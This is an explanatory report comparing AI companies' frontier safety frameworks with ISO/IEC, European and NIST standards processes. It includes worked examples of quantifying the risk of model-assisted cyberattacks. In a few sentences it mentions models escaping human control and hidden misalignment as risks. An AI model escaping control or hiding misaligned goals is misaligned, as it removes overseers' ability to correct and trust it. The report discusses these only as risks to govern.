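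To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, a company has to judge correctly how capable a rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether lowering its own safeguards would add to the total risk. Companies already find it difficult to assess their own models, and rivals keep many of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to decide that a competitor is careless.

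Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards could make things worse. A terrorist might not know about the more dangerous model, might find it hard to use, or might get more help from two models together than from either alone. Accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions, become more likely as more people use poorly protected models. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding the second roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

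Williams and colleagues describe two ways that several clauses could interact. The first is a race to the bottom, in which one careless company sets the standard for everyone. If that company released a powerful model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards to just above that level, and a third company whose clause has no such floor could lower its safeguards all the way to that level. In the second, risk builds gradually. If five companies in turn each accept a change that raises total risk by 5%, the total ends up about 28% higher (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28), even though no single decision looked serious.

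The companies' defence is that strict safeguards achieve little when a comparable model is available without them. Anthropic said in its old clause that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Safeguards also take money and time, so a careful company could fall behind a careless one. The argument is strongest when anyone can download the rival's model, since an attacker could then run it whatever other companies do. It is weak for accidents, where the number of users matters. The GovAI brief compares this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

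Anthropic's old policy set out strong future safeguards that the company could lower if rivals did not match them. Its current policy commits to less by default and sets conditions under which Anthropic will do more. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do as well, without necessarily delaying anything. When competitors have similarly capable models, the evidence needed for the first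 two promises may rarely exist.

### The case for company frameworks

Companies can usually change their frameworks much faster than formal standards can be revised. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it fixed the unclear wording about automated research within six weeks. Companies also know things that outsiders don't. For example, judging whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost requires knowing what those researchers do and what the models cost to run.

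The best argument for company frameworks may be that companies can try out methods before anyone makes them compulsory. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and a safety margin based on testing models well before they reached a danger level. The company found that its teams were running frequent tests when they could have been improving them, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the specific margin, because nobody could reliably predict how large it should be. If a law had fixed those rules in 2023, companies might still be following them. But Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by three days before it changed the rule, and an outsider can't easily tell how far such a change reflects learning rather than convenience.

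Good ideas can also spread. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top" and says that rivals become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in the theory, but companies plausibly do compete for staff in this way. The same influence could lower standards if rivals copy Anthropic's weaker promises.

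### Signs of a weak framework

A reader can spot many weaknesses without any technical knowledge. These are worth looking for:

- Optional verbs. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is much easier to check than its promise to "work toward" regular outside review.
- A threshold that depends on other companies. Under Meta's wording, a model could become less critical because a rival released a similar one.
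- A safeguard with no standard attached. If a company promises "appropriate" or "sufficient" protection, look for a statement of whom the protection should stop and how confident the company must be that it works.
- A threshold with no consequence. The text should say what the company must do, and by when, after a model crosses it.
- An outside check that depends on the company's own judgment. Anthropic must get a full outside review if its Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. The company makes the first of these judgments. Its leadership, board or trust can make the second, and the trust can also request a review at any time.
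- Nobody with the power to say no. Look for a person or body outside the management team whose approval the company needs, both to release a dangerous model and to change the framework.
- Missing history. Without dated old versions and a list of changes, it is hard to tell whether a company met its promise or rewrote it.

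## Tracing how a shared standard was written

A company can rewrite its framework as soon as its leadership agrees. Changing an international standard takes drafting, comments and votes by people from dozens of countries, often over several years. Anyone who knows these steps can tell how settled a draft is and who has had a chance to object to it.

The main international bodies that write AI standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. In 2017 they set up a joint subcommittee for AI, JTC 1/SC 42. Its standards include ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI work.

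### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in Part 1 of their Directives, the rulebook for all their committees. A country can join a committee as a participating member, which has to vote and contribute, or follow the work as an observer. A new standard normally goes through six stages:

1. *Proposal.* A national body, another committee or certain outside organisations can propose a standard. Participating members usually get 12 weeks to vote. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee with 17 or more participating members at least five must promise to supply experts.
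2. *Preparation.* A working group of experts writes a draft and keeps going until its members reach consensus.
3. *Committee.* National bodies comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The committee has to respond to every comment and may circulate several more drafts. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. *Enquiry.* All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote over 12 weeks and can send comments.
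5. *Approval.* National bodies vote on the final draft over six weeks. Nobody can make technical changes at this point, and any comments wait for the next review. A draft that passed its enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.
6. *Publication.* The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard within six weeks.

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. The rest of the time goes to writing drafts and answering comments. Under the Directives, the central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. About three years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a standard on a difficult subject takes.

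The committee must review a first edition within five years. If it confirms the text unchanged, the next review can be up to 12 years away, which is a long time in AI. The committee can start a revision earlier if it thinks one is necessary.

Under these rules, "consensus" requires general agreement and "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important part of those interests. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

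### Counting the votes

To pass, an enquiry draft or a final draft needs at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. The second count includes votes from countries that took no part in writing the standard. ISO requires participating members to vote on an enquiry draft, but voting is optional for other full members.

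Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favor of a draft, and six other countries vote yes. The draft passes the two-thirds test with 70% support among participating members. It also just passes the quarter test, because 9 of the 36 total votes, exactly 25%, are against. If one more non-participating country voted no, 10 of 37 votes (27%) would be against and the draft would fail, even though support among participating members would still be 70%.

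An abstention could also defeat it, because abstentions don't count. If one of the six outside countries abstained instead of voting yes, the opponents would have 9 of 35 votes, or nearly 26%.

The quarter test is usually the harder one to pass. If only participating members voted, a draft would need 75% support to keep opposition to a quarter. In the example, 30% of participating members opposed the draft, and it passed only because of the six outside countries' votes.

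A no vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it. If one of the nine opponents gave none, its vote would not be counted, leaving 8 of 35 against. This rule stops countries from blocking a standard without explanation, but it makes non-technical objections harder to express.

### Who takes part in SC 42

SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the committee's secretariat.

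Experts usually join through a national body. Outside organisations can also become liaison members, which lets them comment and send experts but not vote. ISO lists 25 such organisations at committee level, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and the European Commission. Another three, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, take part in particular working groups. A liaison organisation must be non-profit, so a company that wants to take part normally goes through its national body or a trade association.

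Hosts cannot charge people to attend meetings. Dues from national bodies pay for most of the central offices' work, and a national body or sponsors pay for the meeting rooms. The remaining costs are travel and the experts' time, which ISO/IEC count as part of the total cost. An expert's employer often pays for both, so a large company can take part much more easily than a small charity.

ISO and IEC own the copyright in drafts and finished standards, and they sell the standards. Reading SC 42's working documents requires a user account. The public can therefore find out that a standard exists and what stage it has reached, but often cannot read it for free.

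### Why the European standards ran late

Two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Their joint committee for AI is JTC 21. Most of its work for the Act concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than frontier models as such.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the Act's high-risk requirements were due to take effect, according to a Council of the EU timeline. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to prepare. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the EU has since amended the Act, which will now take full effect in 2028.

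Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the standards bodies had few resources and the timetable was already tight. Some of the Act's requirements had no equivalent in existing international standards, so the committee could not simply adopt one. Its members also had to agree with each other, and it was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees "in memory". Another likely reason is that the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so for the first 14 months the committee was working on standards for a law that could still change.

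In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that if a delayed AI standard did well in its enquiry vote, they would publish it without the usual formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and argues that the process stays inclusive because the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. But comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a serious problem found at that stage could remain in the published text.

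The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, 38 months after the Commission's request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The catalogue of iTeh Standards, which sells the text, records a formal approval vote that closed in June, so CEN and CENELEC seem not to have used the shortcut for this standard. EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes EN 18286 as one of the first standards that will support the Act. Others will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

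The European Commission also has to review each standard before it gets its special legal effect. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this review covers the content as well as the procedure. It is a useful check on the committee, but it adds a step to a process that is already late.

### NIST's public drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has been trying to make the early part of the process faster and more open. In March 2025 it announced "zero drafts", detailed proposals it prepares before a standards body starts work. NIST chooses topics after asking for suggestions, publishes a concept paper, and then revises a draft through rounds of comment. It then submits the draft to a standards body, whose members can change it.

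Anyone can comment by email, without joining a committee or paying to travel, and the comments become part of the public record. SC 42's working documents are much less open. However, NIST decides what goes into the draft, without a vote. Taxpayers fund the work and the drafts are free, although the standards body that takes over a draft may sell the finished version.

One of the pilot project's two topics is documentation, including templates for what developers should publish about models and datasets. The other is how to organise the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST published the first full draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. At the end of July, the testing topic still had only an outline. The pilot had by then taken 16 months to produce one preliminary draft, and the formal process had not begun. Settling arguments in a zero draft may save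 time later, but there is no finished example to show whether it does.

NIST also publishes its own guidance. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of its "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI stands for super intelligence) for public comment. It will replace the AI Risk Management Framework from January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Two weeks earlier, NIST had asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon, and many company thresholds depend on it.

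NIST also runs a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and non-profits that work on AI measurement. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Companies had been selling agents for well over a year by July, when Schlenoff (2026) said in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives* that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

### How independent chairs wrote the EU code

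The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI came from a faster process. The Commission's AI Office organised it, and drafting began in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups. About a thousand participants, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, sent comments. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025.

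The whole process took a little over nine months, a quarter of the time that ISO and IEC allow for a standard to reach its final vote. Even so, the code missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May by about ten weeks.

The chairs read the comments and decided what to change, without a vote by participants. The Commission then assessed the final text and endorsed it. This process let the chairs include a requirement that some companies disliked without first persuading a committee, but it also meant that participants whose comments they rejected could not vote against the text. AI developers had more direct access to the chairs than most participants did, through separate workshops, and could still refuse to sign the final text.

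The Commission paid to run the process and published the code for free. Participants gave their own time, which again favoured organisations with staff to spare.

### What the Frontier Model Forum publishes

The Frontier Model Forum dates from July 2023 and is funded by its member companies. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, all free to read. The Forum published four of the technical reports between 22 April and 4 August 2025, faster than any formal standards body could under its normal rules. The four reports covered testing for dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments.

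The reports mostly describe what member companies already do or agree is sensible. The report on thresholds, for example, describes itself as a survey of common approaches. The reports are useful for learning about current practice but less useful for deciding what companies ought to do, because a survey of common practice is unlikely to include a good practice that no member has adopted.

There is also no public vote or list of comments, so readers cannot tell whether a passage was removed because one company objected. The Forum does describe some open disagreements, such as whether to compare a model's risk with a fixed point in the past or with other models available now.

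The Forum's work can later enter a more formal process. In September 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to draw on the Forum's reports for the testing standard and to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. It also asked that the guidance extend existing ISO and IEC standards instead of displacing them. If NIST agrees, people outside the member companies will be able to comment on these practices and perhaps vote on them, but they will start from a text that the companies helped shape.

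| Route | Who is in the room | Who settles the text | Who pays | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts from national bodies, plus liaison organisations | National bodies, by vote | National bodies, meeting sponsors, and often the experts' employers | Usually not |
| CEN and CENELEC | Experts from European national bodies, plus other stakeholders | National members, by vote | Mostly the same kinds of organisation | Usually not |
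| NIST zero drafts | NIST staff, with comments from anyone | NIST, until a standards body takes over | US taxpayers | The drafts are |
| EU code | Independent chairs and about a thousand participants | The chairs, subject to the Commission's assessment | The Commission, with participants giving their own time | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum's staff and member companies, with some outside experts | The Forum and its members | Member companies | Yes |

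### Are formal standards too slow?

Anthropic went from version 1.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in 34 months. ISO and IEC allow slightly longer than that for a single standard to reach its final vote, so a standard that named particular tests for dangerous capabilities could easily be out of date by the time it was published.

Committees have faster options. They can publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing, if two thirds of the participating members voting approve it. For an urgent need, they can publish a Publicly Available Specification after a single eight-week ballot, which requires only a simple majority. They can also adopt a document that another organisation has already published. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years unless the committee turns it into another kind of document. A good company practice could in principle become an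 international document within months.

Another option is to standardise only what changes slowly. A committee could agree on who must approve a release, what a risk assessment must contain and how a company should record its reasons, and leave the tests to documents that are easier to update. This answers much of the objection for management procedures. It helps less with the question people most want answered, which is how dangerous a model can be before a company must stop.

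Some of the delay is useful because each comment period gives people a chance to find mistakes or object to weak requirements. NIST says that stakeholders want AI standards to arrive quickly and to draw on a wider range of people, and that doing both at once is especially hard. People can still comment under the faster European shortcut, but their comments may come too late to matter.

### Do large firms dominate?

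Large firms have advantages in a process that takes years and relies on volunteers. The US position in SC 42 comes from a committee of INCITS, a body that ANSI accredits to develop standards. In 2024 INCITS listed Amazon, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among its participants. Most of those listed were companies, though there were also several government departments and at least one university. Some of the companies were American branches of foreign firms, such as Nokia and Philips. A multinational can therefore take part in more than one country's committee, which few campaign groups can afford to do.

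There is a similar worry in Europe. Someone preparing a report on AI standardisation asked the Commission about transparency rules and the mix of experts in JTC 21, and later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. JTC 21 had already set up a task group to help a wider range of people take part.

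The usual defence of company involvement is that only countries vote at ISO, and a country with no frontier developer has the same vote as the United States. A firm that wanted to weaken a standard would need many national bodies to agree. Companies also have knowledge that the drafters need, particularly about how frontier models behave before release.

This is a good answer to the claim that a few firms can push through whatever they like, but a weaker one to the claim that they shape the text. By the time of the enquiry vote, a working group may have spent two years deciding what to include, and most countries will be choosing whether to accept a nearly finished draft. An idea that nobody proposed in the working group is unlikely to be added at that point.

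### Should technical committees make value judgements?

Tests can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to build a weapon, but they can't determine how much help is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh a small chance of disaster against the model's benefits, and most of the people who bear the risk do not sit on standards committees.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees with at least part of this. Its report on thresholds says that deciding on acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse" and input from many kinds of people.

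ISO's voting rules make the problem worse. A national body might oppose a draft because its public would not accept the level of risk. If it gave only that reason, the committee's leadership could question whether the comment was technical, and a higher board would settle any dispute. The national body would probably present its objection as technical instead, for example by arguing that the draft gives no basis for the chosen level. Its vote might then still be counted, but the technical argument would hide the real disagreement.

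Choosing a different group of countries also involves a trade-off. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares a small group of like-minded governments with broader groups such as SC 42, whose members include Brazil, Egypt and India. It rates the small group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests frontier safety thresholds as a suitable task for it. Such a group would agree on a threshold more easily because it would exclude many of the people who might object.

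One reply is that a committee can require companies to explain their risk criteria without choosing the criteria itself. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* recommends that future standards ask for clear reasons for each threshold, and that thresholds account for both the likelihood and severity of harm. This avoids giving engineers a political decision but leaves it with the company. It would probably be better for elected governments to set the acceptable level of risk and for committees to work out how to measure it, though governments have mostly not set such a level for frontier AI.

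### Frontier standards now in draft

The most relevant project is American: INCITS is developing a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" (INCITS 594). It is meant to cover the whole process of managing these risks, which include cyberattacks and biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part on 16 June. The framework was therefore still being drafted, and the project was still recruiting contributors, more than two years after the Seoul commitments.

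The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, publicly supports the project. His support makes it likely that the companies' existing practices will influence the draft. The project could also influence international work, because INCITS prepares the US position for SC 42 and could ask ANSI to propose the finished framework there.

SC 42 has related projects, but they cover generative AI or language models in general. In April 2026 it considered ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard from Singapore that is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The ballot on another proposal, ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025), closed on 9 December 2025. Better testing methods would help companies apply their thresholds, but neither project is designed to set the point at which a frontier model is too dangerous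 to release.

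## Comparing both on a single risk

There is no standard for frontier AI yet, but older standards describe how any organisation should decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 memo by researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, compares three of them with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It uses the frameworks as they stood in early 2025, so it is a better guide to the two approaches than to what each company now promises.

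ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, covers any kind of risk in any organisation. The comment period on ISO's draft of the third edition closed on 1 March 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, follows the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds guidance on AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is for people who write product safety standards.

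ISO 31000 and Guide 51 define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A company that followed ISO 31000 could count the profit from a launch as a positive effect and weigh it against the danger to other people. Guide 51's definition leaves out the profit, so it suits severe risks better.

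In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model that criminals could use to break into company networks. Without the model, criminals make 200 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. With the model's help, 3% would succeed.

### Who is responsible

ISO (2018) makes top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board, accountable for supervising that work. The organisation should also name "risk owners", people with the authority to deal with particular risks, and give them enough staff, skills and training. In the example, one executive would own the risk of break-ins, and the board would have to confirm that the safeguards worked.

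Companies also assign responsibility in their frameworks, but the memo found that most frameworks described resources vaguely or not at all. It found little guidance anywhere on how to divide these responsibilities in a company like Microsoft, where frontier AI is one of many businesses.

The frameworks do more than the standards to get information from outside the management team. Some include a procedure for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor Guide 51 explicitly covers, and some provide for outside testing, which is rare in risk management standards. Both would help in the example, because the developer's 3% is a forecast. Reports of real break-ins might be the first sign that it was too low.

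### How much risk is acceptable

Under ISO 31000, an organisation should specify how much risk it may take at the start of the process. It should also decide how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep the measurements consistent, and how to account for several risks together. Suppose the developer decides that expected losses from these break-ins must not exceed $8 million a year. Existing attacks already cost $10 million (200 × 1% × $5 million), so the developer could release the model only if the model and its safeguards together reduced those losses by at least $2 million.

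The developer would also need a reason for choosing $8 million. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so it could not justify the figure from its own budget alone.

Some industries have had numbers like this for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. This limit comes from the regulator, not the airlines or manufacturers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also gives the limits for British nuclear plants. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

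AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which they describe in words and often do not justify. The memo found that they rarely explained how uncertainty had affected their choice of thresholds. Anthropic was among the most open, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It was also unclear whether a company's thresholds matched each other, since a "level 4" for weapons might represent a very different amount of risk from a "level 4" for AI research.

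In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They want an explicit limit because a company without one still sets a limit through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have trouble examining it. A written limit also lets people see when the company relaxes it.

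The standards are clearly stronger here, but ISO 31000 leaves a large gap because it sets no limit for any particular risk. The developer could follow every step, write down its reasons and still choose $80 million.

### Finding the risks

Guide 51 starts with a product's likely users, including vulnerable ones, then covers its intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and then every hazard from installation to disposal. ISO 31000 also covers the limits of the organisation's knowledge and the biases of the people doing the assessment. This approach is thorough, but it suits a product with a definite purpose. A general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody could list them all.

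Companies start from a short list of dangers. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta's tests are similar, except that it does not require a risk to be measurable. These tests keep attention on the worst outcomes, but OpenAI's could also exclude a danger because nobody has yet worked out how to measure it. The invented break-ins might fail OpenAI's severity test, because six losses of $5 million a year are serious for the victims but far from catastrophic.

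The standards are therefore better at finding unexpected or moderate harms, and the frameworks are better prepared for deliberate attackers. Guide 51's examples of people who might misuse a product are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, while Meta works through scenarios in which someone is trying to cause a catastrophe. Engineering methods from other industries might help with both. One is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to its possible causes. According to the memo, few people have explored how well such methods work for frontier AI.

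### Turning test results into a level of risk

The frameworks have the most to offer on testing. Google gives a model extra tools during tests because people who use the finished model will probably add such tools themselves. Meta considers how it plans to release the model. General risk management standards are rarely this specific.

To follow the standards, the developer would have to turn a test score into a level of risk. If the invented model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, the developer would need to estimate how many people would attempt real attacks, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. With the assumed figures, expected losses rise from $10 million to $30 million a year (200 × 3% × $5 million).

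This translation was mostly missing from the five frameworks. The memo found it unclear how companies got from test results to likelihood and severity, or how they combined the results of different kinds of test. When companies relied on comparisons with other models, it was also unclear whether they systematically checked how the differences between the models could affect safety. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, requires such a check before a manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device.

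### Deciding what to do

In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the estimated risk with the limit, which is different from the model evaluations that AI companies run. In the example, the estimated risk of $30 million is more than the limit of $8 million, so the developer should not release the model as it is.

ISO 31000 then gives five options: do nothing further, consider ways to treat the risk, analyse it further, keep the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. Meta's framework is more direct. It links each level of risk to "stop development", "do not release" or "release", which gives outsiders something definite to check. Guide 51 usefully requires a company to judge the risk again after adding safeguards. Microsoft also compared the risk before and after safeguards, but this was less common in the other frameworks.

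A model also poses several risks at once, and companies tend to judge each one separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe a traditional approach, "globally at least equivalent", which allows an organisation to accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. Under this approach, a developer might argue that its model prevents more break-ins than it causes, because defenders use it too. This argument is reasonable when comparing money lost to hackers with money saved from them. It is much harder to apply when comparing stolen money with a small chance of a biological attack. There is also no agreed rule on whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a release.

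### Reducing the risk

Guide 51 ranks safeguards in a fixed order, with safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It puts design first because guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. For an AI model, removing dangerous material from the training data is roughly a design measure, a filter is a guard, and a usage policy is information.

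The developer in the example adds a safeguard by monitoring use of the model, closing attackers' accounts and warning their targets. This stops 80% of attempts and reduces expected losses to $6 million, which is within the limit. The table shows how much this result depends on the safeguard.

| What the safeguard does | Attempts with the model's help | Attempts without it | Expected successes a year | Expected loss |
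|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 80% of attempts completely | 40 | 0 | 1.2 | $6 million |
| Stops 70% of attempts completely | 60 | 0 | 1.8 | $9 million |
| Refuses to help with 80% of attempts, but the criminals attack anyway | 40 | 160 | 2.8 | $14 million |

The last row is a problem for any safeguard that only refuses requests. The criminals still have their earlier methods, and 1% of their attempts still succeed. The model would add $4 million to the $10 million that existing attacks cost. The release would meet an $8 million limit on marginal risk but exceed the limit on total losses.

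The EU code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. The margin should allow for improvements to the model after testing, anything the tests missed, and people getting round the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave this margin out. The developer's $6 million figure is below the $8 million limit, but it would exceed the limit if the safeguard stopped fewer than about 73% of attempts.

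Companies list more relevant safeguards than the standards do, including filtering misuse and releasing a model in stages. The standards' guidance on planning is better. Under ISO 31000, a plan should state why the organisation chose each measure, who is responsible, what resources they need, when they will finish and how to measure success. The organisation should then document the remaining risk and keep monitoring it. ISO 31000 also includes the option of sharing the risk, for example through insurance. This is less suitable for public safety because insurance could protect the developer's finances but wouldn't prevent the break-ins.

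### What a capability threshold would have shown

Suppose the developer had no limit on losses, only a threshold for models that can carry out this kind of break-in without expert help. The developer could easily conclude from testing that its model was below the threshold, since 97% of attempts still fail, and would then add no safeguards even though losses had tripled. If the model reached the threshold, the developer would know it needed safeguards but would have no basis for deciding whether stopping 80% of attempts was enough.

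The threshold leaves out the number of attackers, the cost of each success, the strength of the victims' defences and the tools that criminals already have. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds in general mainly show that harm is possible. For example, the public could not tell from OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra how many successful attacks to expect.

Thresholds have advantages. A company can test for a capability before release without knowing how criminals behave. It is also harder for a company to explain away a failed test than to adjust one of four uncertain numbers in a calculation.

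Expected loss can mislead too. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $6 billion has an expected loss of $6 million, the same as the developer's remaining break-ins, but few people would consider the two risks equally acceptable. For severe risks, a company should therefore state likelihood and severity separately, which Guide 51's definition of risk allows.

The two methods can be used together. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measured level of danger with a measured level of protection, and using a risk model to show that the pair keeps the risk within the limit. In the example, the rule might be that if test scores imply a 3% success rate, the safeguard must stop at least 74% of attempts. Staff could apply this rule as quickly as an ordinary threshold, and outsiders could see where the 74% came from.

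### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The obvious objection is that the 3% is a guess, because nobody has seen criminals use a model that hasn't been released. For some dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, there is no relevant history. ISO 31000 warns that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, especially when the consequences are severe, and ISO/IEC 23894 notes that historical information about AI can be limited.

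A precise number can also make weak evidence look strong. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and small changes are enough to change the result. If the developer's safeguard stopped only 70% of attempts, the loss would be $9 million and the release would fail. Lowering the assumed success rate from 3% to 2% would bring the loss back to $6 million, and the release would pass.

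One reply is to give ranges. If experts thought the model would raise the success rate to between 2% and 6%, expected losses with the original safeguard would be between $4 million and $12 million. The developer would have to decide in advance whether to use its best estimate or the top of the range. A cautious developer would hold the model back, and anyone who disagreed could see which number to dispute.

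Another reply is that expert judgement can be more disciplined than a guess. Nuclear safety assessors already use it where data are scarce. The experts follow a fixed procedure, giving reasons for their estimates and stating how uncertain they are. The estimates may still be wrong, but they are easier to challenge.

Companies can also use words instead of numbers. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to describe likelihood either way, and the EU code accepts qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as combinations such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Anthropic, for example, calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely". Two readers can agree that a risk is "unlikely" without noticing that one means 5% and the other 30%. Verbal ratings are much more useful if the company also explains what evidence led to them and what would change its mind.

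The best choice probably depends on the risk. Past cyberattacks and their costs are on record, so a range with stated assumptions seems achievable. For loss of control, a number would mostly express someone's opinion, and the reasons behind it would matter more. Discrimination and human rights violations are difficult in another way, because even well-documented harms may not be measurable on a scale.

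### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

The most direct attempts so far concern cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure much like the invented example, but with many more steps. The researchers choose a realistic attack scenario, divide it into stages and estimate the risk without AI. For each quantity in the scenario, they then choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as an indicator, and experts estimate how the quantity would change for models at different levels of performance.

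The experts follow the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each gives a best guess and a confidence interval, and the procedure includes a four-step question format that reduces overconfidence.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies these ideas by combining the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which a change to one stage of an attack affects the others. Repeated random draws from the network then give a range for the total harm. The study separates AI's effect on how well attacks work from its effect on how many there are, which the invented example does not do. If the model in that example also raised the number of attempts from 200 to 300, the developer's remaining loss would be $9 million instead of $6 million. The researchers also had language models produce estimates and compared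 them with human ones. Using language models this way could make it cheaper to update the figures as models improve.

Ziosi and colleagues describe how Rodriguez's team looks for the most expensive stages of a cyberattack and estimates how much AI would reduce their cost. Wisakanto's team adapted techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm. But in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found little research on how to measure frontier AI risk, and little guidance on how to present an estimate without hiding its uncertainty.

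Even a careful range can be too narrow. The confidence intervals in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cover the experts' uncertainty about the numbers within a given scenario, but not the possibility that criminals will use the model for a kind of attack that none of the scenarios include.

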